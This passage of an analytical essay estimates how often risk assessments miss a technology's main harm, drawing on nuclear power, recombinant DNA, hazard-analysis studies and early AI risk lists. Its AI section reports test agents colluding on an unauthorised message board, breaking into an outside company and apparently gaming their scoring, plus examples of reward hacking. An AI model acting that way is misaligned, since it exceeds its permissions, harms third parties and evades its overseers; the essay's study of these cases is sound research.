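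Foresight is also one of the four steps that Katzman and colleagues recommend, and the miss rate measures how often that step fails. A team that expects to miss one dominant harm in twenty might put most of its effort into preventing the harms on its list. If it expects to miss one in two, it should put more effort into monitoring and preparing for surprises.

### The number left in the assessment

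An analyst who refuses to use any past rate still has to enter something for unlisted harms in the risk assessment. If the analyst enters "unknown", a manager who compares the total cost of the listed harms with the price of a safety measure is treating the cost of the unlisted ones as zero, which the analyst never meant to imply.

Zero is a particularly bad estimate under the logarithmic rule that some forecasting contests use. A forecaster who gave an event the probability *p* scores ln(*p*) if it happens. An estimate of 40 per cent scores −0.9, 1 per cent scores −4.6, and zero scores minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this penalty as a reason forecasters might overstate rare risks, but it is also a reason not to leave unlisted harms out of the total.

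The critics could answer that analysts should stop calculating totals. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to drop what they call "the charade of quantification" about extinction. But a decision can imply a probability even if nobody writes one down. Suppose that a product's dominant harm, if nobody had listed it, would do €2 billion of damage, and that releasing the product in stages would cost €100 million and prevent half of that damage. The staged release is then worth its cost whenever the probability that the dominant harm is unlisted is above 10 per cent. A company that considers only these costs and refuses to stage the release is acting as though the probability is lower.

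### Ranges and general safeguards

People who distrust any single rate can use a range, though a range from zero to 100 per cent wouldn't help them decide. If the plausible reference classes gave probabilities between 20 and 60 per cent, and the staged release would be worthwhile throughout that range, the company wouldn't need to choose among the classes. If another plausible class gave 5 per cent, the decision would depend on whether AI belongs in that class.

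Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who questioned their confidence added that such policies should also help if the risk is high.

Tokson prefers the "maximin" rule when a technology carries a real but uncertain risk of catastrophe. Governments following it choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. The rule doesn't require an exact probability, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk is large enough to count. It is also hard to apply to unlisted harms, because nobody can describe the worst of them.

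General safeguards are the most practical answer, because some of them work without anyone identifying the harm in advance. For extreme risks from AI, Makrehchi suggests capability thresholds, independent audits, staged deployment, "kill-switches" and international coordination. A capability threshold works only if somebody has already identified a dangerous ability. Staged deployment and kill switches can limit many kinds of damage if somebody notices the problem in time. Katzman and colleagues recommend monitoring systems and ways for the public to report harms that developers didn't foresee, which would make problems easier to notice. These measures would do less to limit slow-acting harms or harms from models that people have already downloaded.

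## Whether organised anticipation has found more of the harms

The view that history overstates the problem for AI depends on whether people who searched early and deliberately for the harms of earlier technologies missed fewer of the important ones. Scientists or governments searched this way for the harms of nuclear power, recombinant DNA and nanotechnology. Engineers and hospital staff have compared their own lists of hazards with actual accidents, which comes closer to measuring the share of harms that a search misses than any study of public alarms does.

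### Nuclear power

The US government estimated the worst harm nuclear power could do almost from the start. In 1957, the year the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, the Atomic Energy Commission published a study of what a large release of radioactive material could do. Its worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The analysts assumed a release without working out how it would happen, so engineers could learn little from the study about which parts of a reactor to strengthen.

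The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 examined the causes of reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about sixty people who spent three years drawing event trees and fault trees for two American reactors. They found that smaller leaks, failed equipment and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk of a core meltdown than the sudden break of a large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on.

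Four years later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Rasmussen's team had emphasised this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, although they had not analysed a reactor of that design. The health damage was too small to measure, according to *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of historical cases by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

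Some engineers already knew about this fault. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators had made the same mistake but noticed it in time. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos asking for clearer instructions to operators. Those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when its valve stuck.

A similar warning preceded the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the worst reactor accident so far. Soviet engineers had discovered in 1983 that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly raise its power. They did not correct the fault or properly warn the operators. About 30 people died within three months, and AI Impacts cites a disputed World Health Organization estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths.

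At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup generators and three reactors lost their cooling. Rasmussen's team had listed the loss of all electrical power, but judged that earthquakes would add little to the total risk. Staff at the plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above the roughly 6 metres the plant could withstand, but the company had not built new defences.

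The Fukushima evacuation probably killed more people than the radiation. AI Impacts gives an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths, most likely too few to detect. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the strain of the disaster and its aftermath, many of them among elderly people who had to leave home or hospital. The Reactor Safety Study had treated evacuation mainly as a protective measure and an expense.

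Because of Chernobyl, the dominant harm of reactor accidents is the release of radioactive material from a damaged core. A published list included that harm by 1957, so nuclear power counts as a hit. A historian who required the list to include Chernobyl's control-rod fault would count nuclear power as a miss, and one who studied only Fukushima might count the evacuation deaths as a miss too.

### Recombinant DNA

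In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work.

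In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how recombinant DNA research could resume. They worried about bacteria that might carry genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank with precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would die outside them. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years.

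Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to a recombinant organism that escaped from a laboratory. The precautions may have prevented one, but it looks more likely that the danger was small, because researchers later did many of the feared experiments under looser rules without causing an outbreak.

The organisers knew about the issues of biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people but deliberately left both off the agenda. At the time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop weapons using genetic engineering.

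The participants also paid most attention to organisms that might escape, and less to products that companies would sell. In 1989 a contaminated food supplement, L-tryptophan, made about 1,500 Americans ill and killed more than 30. The Japanese company that made it had used genetically modified bacteria but had also changed its filtering process, and investigators never settled which change was responsible.

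So far, recombinant DNA has no clear dominant harm, and a historian can't yet score it as a hit or a miss.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology means making materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired an American government working group on its health and environmental effects, describes the search for its harms in an article for The Conversation. People in the field had seen the public turn against genetically modified crops and feared the same reaction. A 2003 law committed the American research programme to involving a wide range of people. Government agencies, companies, campaigners and the OECD all took part in the wider effort, which examined toxicity, pollution, regulation and ethics. Maynard says it felt like a game of whack-a-mole, because every solution seemed to bring a new problem.

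The most famous fear was "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying machines turn all the matter on Earth into copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler described it in 1986, and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, publicised it in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Nobody has built such machines, and Drexler later argued that useful nanotechnology would not need them.

Toxicologists had a more ordinary worry, that people might breathe in very small fibres. They already knew that inhaling long, thin asbestos fibres causes disease. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the same kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic in 2014.

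Companies have sold products containing nanomaterials for more than twenty years, and no epidemic has followed. But asbestos can take several decades to cause cancer, so this record is not yet reassuring. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) listed nanotechnology among subjects of "potential yet contested harm". Maynard considers the effort a success, partly because the field has thrived. However, he helped lead it, and an industry can thrive even if some of its harms have not been found.

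### Surprise despite large budgets

The American geographer Robert Kates examined hazards from all technologies in *Managing Technological Hazards*, a chapter of the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986). His research group calculated that technological hazards had cost the United States the equivalent of 7 to 12 per cent of its gross national product in 1979. About half of this was spent on managing the hazards, and the rest was damage. Despite that spending, Kates wrote, "surprise persists and, paradoxically, grows", and he estimated that the world had about two hazardous surprises a year.

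Kates thought that new hazards surprise people partly because societies have managed earlier ones successfully. In countries that have conquered most infectious diseases, a new one is astonishing. He also thought that technology would keep producing new hazards, however well governments and companies organised the search for them.

Some of Kates's examples support this better than others. AIDS is a natural disease, and a suicide truck bomb is a deliberate attack. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, shocked the world, but engineers from the parent company had reported two years earlier that a toxic release was possible there. Kates notes that Three Mile Island surprised the public and most scientists even though some assessors had allowed for such an accident. He was counting events that surprised people, which can include harms that others had already identified.

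Toxic shock syndrome, which doctors linked to highly absorbent tampons, is a better example of an unlisted harm. So is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the earth. Scientists proposed it in the early 1980s, after governments had spent almost forty years and a great deal of money studying the effects of nuclear weapons. Researchers still disagree about how severe the cooling would be, but by some estimates it would kill more people than the explosions. If those estimates are right, the government studies had missed the main harm of a nuclear war.

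Kates did not count the harms that experts foresaw over the same period, so we cannot tell whether two surprises a year were a large or small share of the harms.

### Checking hazard lists against incidents

Engineers have standard methods for listing hazards. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team works through the drawings of a plant and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with each flow, pressure and temperature. For "more pressure" in a particular pipe, for example, the team asks what could cause it and what would happen next. In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, a team divides a process into steps and asks how each could go wrong.

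Researchers have seldom tested how much these methods miss, as the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas complained in his dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. One test, described in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), is to compare the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that people reported over a system's lifetime. Such a study starts from the harms, so it can count the misses that studies of public alarms leave out. For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy collected 51 incidents from seven Finnish plants and 18 from a data bank to make this kind of comparison.

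*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports two of Suokas's results for HAZOP. Analysts using it found 89 per cent of the hazards that all the methods in the experiment had revealed and that HAZOP should be able to find, but only 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports. The gap suggests that comparing one method with another can make a list of hazards look more complete than it is.

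Two teams in the same English hospital trust used FMEA to list what could go wrong when staff gave patients two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. The other nine were seven omitted doses and two prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often.

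At a British cancer centre, seven staff identified 36 ways in which radiotherapy for lung cancer could fail. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, then examined 38 incidents from a two-year period and found that the list did not cover 13 of them. Nine of the 13 were delays or problems with appointments. Only one was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

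| Test | Compared with | Share not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP, in Suokas's experiments | Hazards in accident reports | 29% |
| Antibiotics (Shebl and colleagues) | 22 incidents | 41% |
| Lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 38 incidents | 34% |

These figures don't show how often dominant harms were missed. Most of the hospital incidents did little or no damage, and none of the radiotherapy incidents was worse than minor. The hospital figures also count incidents rather than kinds of harm, so the omitted dose, which is one kind, counts seven times.

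Precautions against known problems probably inflate these figures. If precautions at the cancer centre halved the number of incidents of the listed types from 50 to 25, then without them the 13 unlisted incidents would have been 21 per cent of the total instead of 34 per cent.

On the other hand, these teams were studying familiar treatments. Staff had already reported most of the failures the teams missed, so the teams could have looked them up. People who list the harms of a new technology have no such records, but they may have far more time than the radiotherapy team, which spent about 30 hours in total.

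### How far independent teams agree

Before a system has accident reports, analysts can compare the lists of hazards that separate teams have made for it. The more the lists overlap, the fewer hazards the teams have probably missed.

Caseley and colleagues estimated the number by a method that biologists use to count animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half the population. For two lists with *N₁* and *N₂* hazards, of which *N₁₂* are on both, the estimated total is

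N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

They applied it to two companies competing for a British defence contract. Each company had listed the hazards of its own design for the same vehicle-mounted equipment and had spent about 350 hours on three closely related safety tasks. Independent auditors matched up the lists halfway through the competition and again at the end. The last row of the table shows the result of the same formula for the two hospital teams, whose lists of 50 failures had only 17 in common.

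| Comparison | First list | Second list | On both | Found by either | Estimated total | Share each team found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors, halfway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 84 | 48–55% |
| Defence contractors, at the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 | 85–88% |
| Hospital teams | 50 | 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 34% |

The contractors' lists became much more alike, which suggests that further work helped. Some of the early differences arose because the contractors had different designs and the customer was still considering extra features it later dropped. Even so, one contractor had overlooked excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both of which seem obvious in hindsight.

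The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Both teams followed the same safety standard and used checklists and experience of similar projects. If a fifth of the hazards were ones that both teams were bound to miss, the formula would estimate only the number of the rest. The true total would then be about 59 instead of 47, and each team would have found about 70 per cent of them.

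Teams that list the same hazard may also disagree about how severe it is. The contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. Their ratings differed by one level for seven hazards, by two levels for three, and by three levels for two, which one company rated negligible and the other catastrophic. Differences between the designs explained some of these disagreements.

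Results also depend on who runs the exercise. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten oil and gas operators and found that most had altered the standard HAZOP procedure. They wrote that whether a study is complete in practice depends critically on the skill of the leader and the team.

MacGregor's *Results Matter* compared HAZOP reviews with a method that follows the flow of material through a plant and considers the failure of each component in turn. At an oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble and the other method produced 93. At a gas well, the figures were 67 and 119. The HAZOP team at the oil facility listed nearly as many causes as the other method for the first section of the plant but only a fifth as many for the last, perhaps because its members were tired or short of time.

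MacGregor runs an engineering company, promotes the rival method and applied it in these comparisons, so the comparisons are not neutral. The HAZOP teams also found some causes that only people who worked at the site would know about. But MacGregor cites a review that supports the same conclusion. It covered 21 serious American chemical accidents between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died, and found that the most frequent contributing failure was that the people reviewing the plant's hazards had not identified a credible cause.

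### Action taken decades ahead

Many people who work on AI risk are trying to prevent harms they expect years or decades from now. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for earlier efforts of this kind. He took 20 leads from internet searches, friends and colleagues, and people who responded to a reward offer. He then scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and calculated a weighted average.

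| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| How many years ahead people acted | 20 |
| How little feedback they had while developing a solution | 10 |
| How complex a prediction the solution required | 5 |
| How new the threat was | 3 |
| How severe it was | 2 |
| How little support they had from other scientists | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to that threat | 2 |

The score measures how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not whether the effort succeeded. Korzekwa found enough information to score 19 of the 20 cases, and their average was 5.6. Antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11. The year 2000 computer problem scored 5.76. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol scored lower, at 3.74, because he was responding to damage that had already begun. Asilomar, which Korzekwa included for comparison, scored about 5.7.

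None of the cases clearly matched the other comparison, the physicist Leó Szilárd, who scored 7.24. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes what he did. In 1934 he filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction and pointed out that it could produce explosions. Scientists did not discover fission, the reaction used in atomic bombs, until late 1938. Szilárd offered the patent to the British War Office to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but he persuaded the Admiralty to take it in 1936. Most other scientists showed no interest for at least five years. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb.

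Szilárd's case shows that one person can foresee a new danger in some detail before most experts take it seriously. But his warning would not have counted as a listed harm in the 1930s, because he worked to keep it secret. H. G. Wells described atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, but a novel is not a risk list. The weapons he imagined also burned indefinitely instead of exploding once.

Korzekwa found that the cases differed most from work on AI risk in how much feedback people had. The cases averaged only 3.8 on that criterion, and none scored above 7, which means people could usually learn as they went along. People preparing New Orleans for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss planned their mountain defences after watching other countries' wars. Korzekwa offers two interpretations. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those who work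 on AI will have it too. Or AI may be unusual, because people may get only one chance to control a very capable system.

Each may be right about different harms. A company can learn from the first thousand frauds that criminals commit with its model, but it could learn much less from earlier mistakes if a system permanently escaped human control.

The scores are rough. Korzekwa did all the rating himself and spent about half an hour on each case. He also estimated the range of scores he might give after several hours of study, and for more than half of the cases the top of that range was above Szilárd's score. Years of warning and lack of feedback together make up about two-thirds of the weight, so other weights could change the ranking considerably.

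Longer investigation might change the scores considerably, as the highest-scoring case shows. AI Impacts credits Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, with warning about resistance in 1945, more than 20 years before the first documented cases. But doctors were already reporting penicillin-resistant bacteria in the 1940s. With that correction, the case would lose most of its points on the criterion that counts most.

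Like the studies of public alarms, the survey includes only dangers that somebody identified, so even a larger version could not show what share of dangers everyone missed.

### What organised search finds well and badly

Organised search has worked best when the harm follows from something scientists already know about the technology. Physicists knew that a reactor core contained enough radioactive material to kill thousands of people, and only had to consider what would happen if it escaped. Toxicologists knew how asbestos harmed people and looked for the same effect in a similar fibre.

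People who search for harms in advance are worse at finding those that come from how people behave around a technology. Examples include the deaths after the Fukushima evacuation and the missing antibiotic doses. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, describes a hospital where doctors ordered treatments through a computer system meant to reduce medical errors. The death rate among patients rose significantly because the system did not perform as expected in real conditions. A team that studies only the equipment, or only the official procedure, is likely to miss harms like these.

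Analysts also have trouble with events that cross the boundary of what they are studying. Rasmussen's team analysed reactors one at a time, whereas the Fukushima tsunami disabled several at once. The HAZOP team at MacGregor's oil facility listed no general failures, such as a power cut or a large fire. Analysts draw a boundary to make the work manageable, and a wider one takes more time.

Harms that depend on undiscovered science, such as nuclear winter, are the hardest to find. Andrews also studied CFCs, thalidomide, drones and Facebook's news feed, and concludes that people often fail to prevent harm before an innovation is introduced, then try to prevent it before the innovation is widely used.

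### How much a few chosen cases can show

Of the three technologies that people studied in advance, only nuclear power has a dominant harm clear enough to score. That one hit is weak evidence, because even with a miss rate of 40 per cent, a single technology would be a hit 60 per cent of the time. If recombinant DNA and nanotechnology eventually counted as hits too, the same miss rate would still produce three hits in a row about 22 per cent of the time.

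The three are also not a fair sample of technologies. Governments are more likely to pay for a search when a danger is already obvious, as it was for nuclear energy after Hiroshima. CFCs seemed harmless, so few people looked for their harms. The technologies studied early may therefore have had harms that were easier to find. A lower miss rate among them would not prove that the search was responsible.

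A better comparison would keep the technology the same and change the amount of searching. The two hospital teams come close to this. One team alone listed 50 possible failures and the two together listed 83, so a second search added many more. But neither team thought of omitted doses, which were the most common failure.

A historian could try something similar for whole technologies. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995, published about 750 studies. They are dated and public, and many discuss the possible harms of a particular technology. The historian could pair each technology the office studied with a similar one it did not, and compare the miss rates of the two groups.

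## How well lists of AI harms have done so far

Some lists of AI's harms are already old enough to check. Researchers have published them since at least 2016, and by late 2026 many kinds of harm had occurred to compare them with. If the lists did well, people seem to have foreseen AI's harms better than those of CFCs, and organised efforts to foresee them may be one reason. If the lists did badly, it is harder to argue that people will miss no larger a share of harms with AI than they did with past technologies.

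### Three dated lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning unintended harm from a system's poor design. It illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route ("negative side effects"). It might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess ("reward hacking", or meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. On a factory floor, it might use methods that are safe only in an office. And because its owners can't check every decision, it might throw away things they wanted to keep. Amodei and colleagues left privacy, security, fairness and economics to others.

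In February 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) listed ways people might use AI to attack others. It covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. Its examples include automated hacking, imitated voices, manipulated videos, targeted propaganda and swarms of thousands of tiny drones. It left out accidents and indirect dangers such as mass unemployment.

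Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a list of risks from language models in December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and revised it in 2022. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the revised list as 20 entries. Weidinger's team marked ten as "observed", including offensive language and leaks of private information, and ten as "anticipated", including fraud and help with cyberattacks. Only the anticipated entries can show foresight, because the observed harms were already happening.

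### The coding rule

For each harm, a list gets one of three verdicts:

- Named: an entry describes how the harm would come about, in enough detail for somebody to choose a safeguard.
- Broad: an entry covers the harm only under a wide heading, or describes similar damage that comes about in another way.
- Absent: no entry covers the harm.

The verdicts are based only on the summary entries: the five problems from 2016, the threats in the 2018 report's executive summary, and DeepMind's 20 entries. All three documents discuss more examples in their main text, and counting those would probably change some verdicts from broad to named. An asterisk marks harms outside the subject a list set out to cover. These still count as absent, because someone who relied on that list alone would have had no warning of them.

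| Harm | *Concrete Problems* (2016) | *Malicious Use* (2018) | DeepMind (2021–22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into another company's computers during a test | Named | Broad | Broad |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Absent* | Named | Broad |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Absent* | Broad | Absent* |
| Hacking by criminals and spies who use AI | Absent* | Named | Named |
| Invented court cases in legal documents | Broad | Absent* | Named |
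| Emotional dependence and delusions linked to chatbots | Absent | Absent* | Broad |
| Schoolwork that chatbots wrote | Absent* | Absent* | Absent |
| Feared harm that fell short: AI fakes that swing elections | Absent* | Named | Named |

The verdicts on voice fraud and hacking are fairly well supported. In 2019, a year after Brundage and colleagues warned about imitated voices, criminals copied the voice of a German executive and persuaded the head of a British subsidiary to transfer €220,000. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding assistant to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few.

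DeepMind's list also includes harm from false or poor information "in medicine or law", which is close to what happened in 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. But DeepMind had marked this risk as observed, so the entry is better evidence that it noticed an existing problem than that it foresaw a new one.

### Disputable entries

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and published a technical report in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It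 concluded that the main aim seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

That is close to reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues also predicted that accidents would become a greater concern as AI systems became more autonomous and worked in more complicated surroundings. An engineer who took their paper seriously would have had a reason to put the scoring system out of the agents' reach. But the robot in their paper works alone, and none of the five problems involves an attack on an outside company, so a strict coder could change the rating from "named" to "broad".

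Brundage and colleagues warned of manipulated video as a political danger, but its main use has been sexual. A Reddit user had already begun posting face-swapped pornography in late 2017, a few months before their report came out, and in 2019 the company Deeptrace found that 96 per cent of the fake videos it counted online were pornographic. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Labelling fake footage does little for somebody whose colleagues have seen a fake nude picture of her, but a coder who thinks "manipulated video" is specific enough to suggest a safeguard like this might still score the harm as named.

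The chatbot entry combines two harms, emotional dependence and delusions. DeepMind anticipated that people might treat a chatbot as human and rely on it too much, which is close to emotional dependence. None of the 20 entries mentions delusions. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, so those shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them would have been ill anyway. If delusions had their own row, all three lists would score "absent", unless a coder counted a chatbot that flatters users' false beliefs, because it was trained to win their approval, as another case of reward hacking.

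Schoolwork is the only row marked "absent" for all three lists, but OpenAI did list the harm elsewhere. In its 2020 paper introducing GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, it included "fraudulent academic essay writing" among the model's possible misuses. A harm counts as unlisted only if it is missing from every published list, so checking just three can understate foresight but not overstate it.

Fears about AI's effect on elections were widespread before 2024, when countries with about half the world's population were due to vote. The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the following two years. Afterwards Meta said that AI-generated material on elections, politics and social issues had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during the main elections. Meta has a commercial interest in that conclusion,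 and fact-checkers may have missed some fakes, but no fake clearly decided an election. Brundage and colleagues described attacks by swarms of thousands of tiny drones, but no such attack had become public when their five-year period ended in 2023.

### What rate the table gives

Together, the three lists named four of the seven harms that occurred and covered two others broadly. They missed three of the seven (43 per cent) if only a named mechanism counts as a hit, or one (14 per cent) if a broad heading is enough. Under the first standard, a stricter coder who downgraded the Hugging Face entry would count four misses (57 per cent).

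None of these figures is a miss rate, because a miss rate counts only dominant harms. Nobody knows yet which of AI's harms will do the most damage, and that harm may not be in the table.

Hindsight also affects the choice of lists and harms. People remember the 2016 and 2018 lists partly because they contained good predictions, and lists that contained bad ones are easier to forget. The harms are ones that became public and drew attention, which leaves out harms that nobody has noticed and dangers that developers read about and prevented.

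### Lists written before 2021

The MIT AI Risk Repository allows a test with less hindsight, because Slattery and colleagues chose its documents by fixed criteria, whether or not the lists in them proved accurate. A table shows which of the repository's 24 risk subdomains each document covers. Five of the 74 documents date from 2020 or earlier: two from 2016, two from 2018 and one from 2020.

Together the five covered 17 of the 24 subdomains. The seven they left out were:

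- toxic content
- unequal performance for different groups
- false or misleading information
- the loss of a shared view of reality
- the devaluing of human work, such as art and writing
- competition between developers
- risks from several AI systems interacting

That is 29 per cent of today's headings. The missing headings include one for the best-known fault of chatbots, that they state false things with confidence. None of the five documents had an entry in the misinformation domain. All five date from before most people had used a fluent language model, when AI was better known for recognising faces and playing Go.

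The figure overstates how little people knew, because the Repository doesn't contain every early list. The reports by Amodei and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues are not among the 74. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues mentioned a "race to the bottom" among competing AI developers, but only to say it was outside their subject. Researchers had also shown by 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on other people.

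The Repository's first version, in 2024, had 23 subdomains. The 24th, added later, covers risks from several AI systems interacting. Only five of the documents (7 per cent) discuss these risks, and all five date from 2024 or 2025. So the subject reached these lists one or two years before hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. That attack also happened during testing, before release, and only 13 per cent of the risks in the database concern the period before a system is in use.

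### Familiar harms that still surprised developers

Even when a list correctly predicts a harm, the people building AI systems may not expect it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes several failures that happened twice. In 2015 Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, and in 2021 Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates. In 2016 a Microsoft chatbot learned hate speech from users and repeated it, and in 2020 a South Korean company's chatbot insulted gay and disabled people.

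They blame a lack of awareness. In a 2019 survey they cite, over half of the machine learning practitioners who answered said they had found serious problems only after releasing a system. Some of those problems may have been new, but the repeated cases were not, and a longer list would not have prevented them. Feffer and colleagues built a class in a university course around the incident database. Students read about past cases and then reported one that the database lacked. The class made them more aware of how serious AI's harms can be, but Feffer and colleagues didn't test whether it would help them imagine a harm with no precedent.

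### How much of the field one list covers

In the Repository's March 2026 edition, the average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest cover one and the broadest covers 20. A company that based its safety review on an average list would omit two-thirds of the subdomains.

Average coverage has not improved as people have written more lists. When the database had 43 documents, MIT CSAIL found that they covered an average of 34 per cent of 23 subdomains. With 74 documents, the average is 33 per cent of 24 subdomains. The best single list has improved, from covering about 70 per cent to covering 83 per cent.

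Some of the shortfall is deliberate. One document covers only harm to animals, and another covers only interactions between AI systems. But few are that narrow, and most of the documents leave out important subjects.

| Subdomain | Share of documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Lack of capability or reliability | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
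| Governance failure | 27% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% |
| Competition between developers | 21% |
| Interactions between several AI systems | 7% |
| The welfare of AI systems themselves | 3% |

These figures are generous in one respect, because a document gets credit for a subdomain if a single entry falls within it. A list can therefore cover "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" without mentioning cloned voices. Under the coding rule used above, many of these entries would count only as broad. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a framework for auditing AI systems, similarly criticizes the Repository for cataloguing risks without explaining how to measure any of them.

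Slattery and colleagues also based their subdomains on DeepMind's 2022 list, adding headings for risks that didn't fit, including a seventh domain for failures of AI systems. DeepMind's list is therefore likely to score better than one that divides the subject differently. Slattery and colleagues haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the same risks the same way. They also didn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so a list gets as much credit for covering a minor risk as a catastrophic one.

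### Estimating what two lists both left out

An analyst can estimate how many harms two lists have both missed by using capture–recapture, the fish-counting method that Caseley and colleagues applied to defence contractors. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) reports that researchers have used it to estimate the number of faults in large computer programs and of academic articles on a subject.

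Suppose one list has 20 harms and another has 15, with 10 on both. The first list contains two-thirds of the second list's harms. If the lists are independent, the first should also contain about two-thirds of all harms, so the formula gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists have 25 different harms between them, so about 5 are on neither.

We can test the method on the Repository's subdomains because we know there are 24. For pairs of real documents, the table compares the number of missing subdomains that the formula predicts with the actual number.

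| Pair | First list | Second list | On both | On either | Estimated total | Predicted missing | Missing out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese standards bodies, 2024 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 18 | 21 | 3 | 6 |
| DeepMind, 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| US standards body, and Critch and Russell | 10 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 40 | 27 | 11 |

The American and Chinese lists are the fairest pair, since different governments published them in the same year. Even for this pair, the formula predicts only half the number of subdomains that both lists left out.

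The result for DeepMind arises because many of the same people wrote the 2022 and 2023 lists, and the later one repeats every subdomain in the earlier one. When the overlap is this complete, the formula's estimate of what is left to find is zero.

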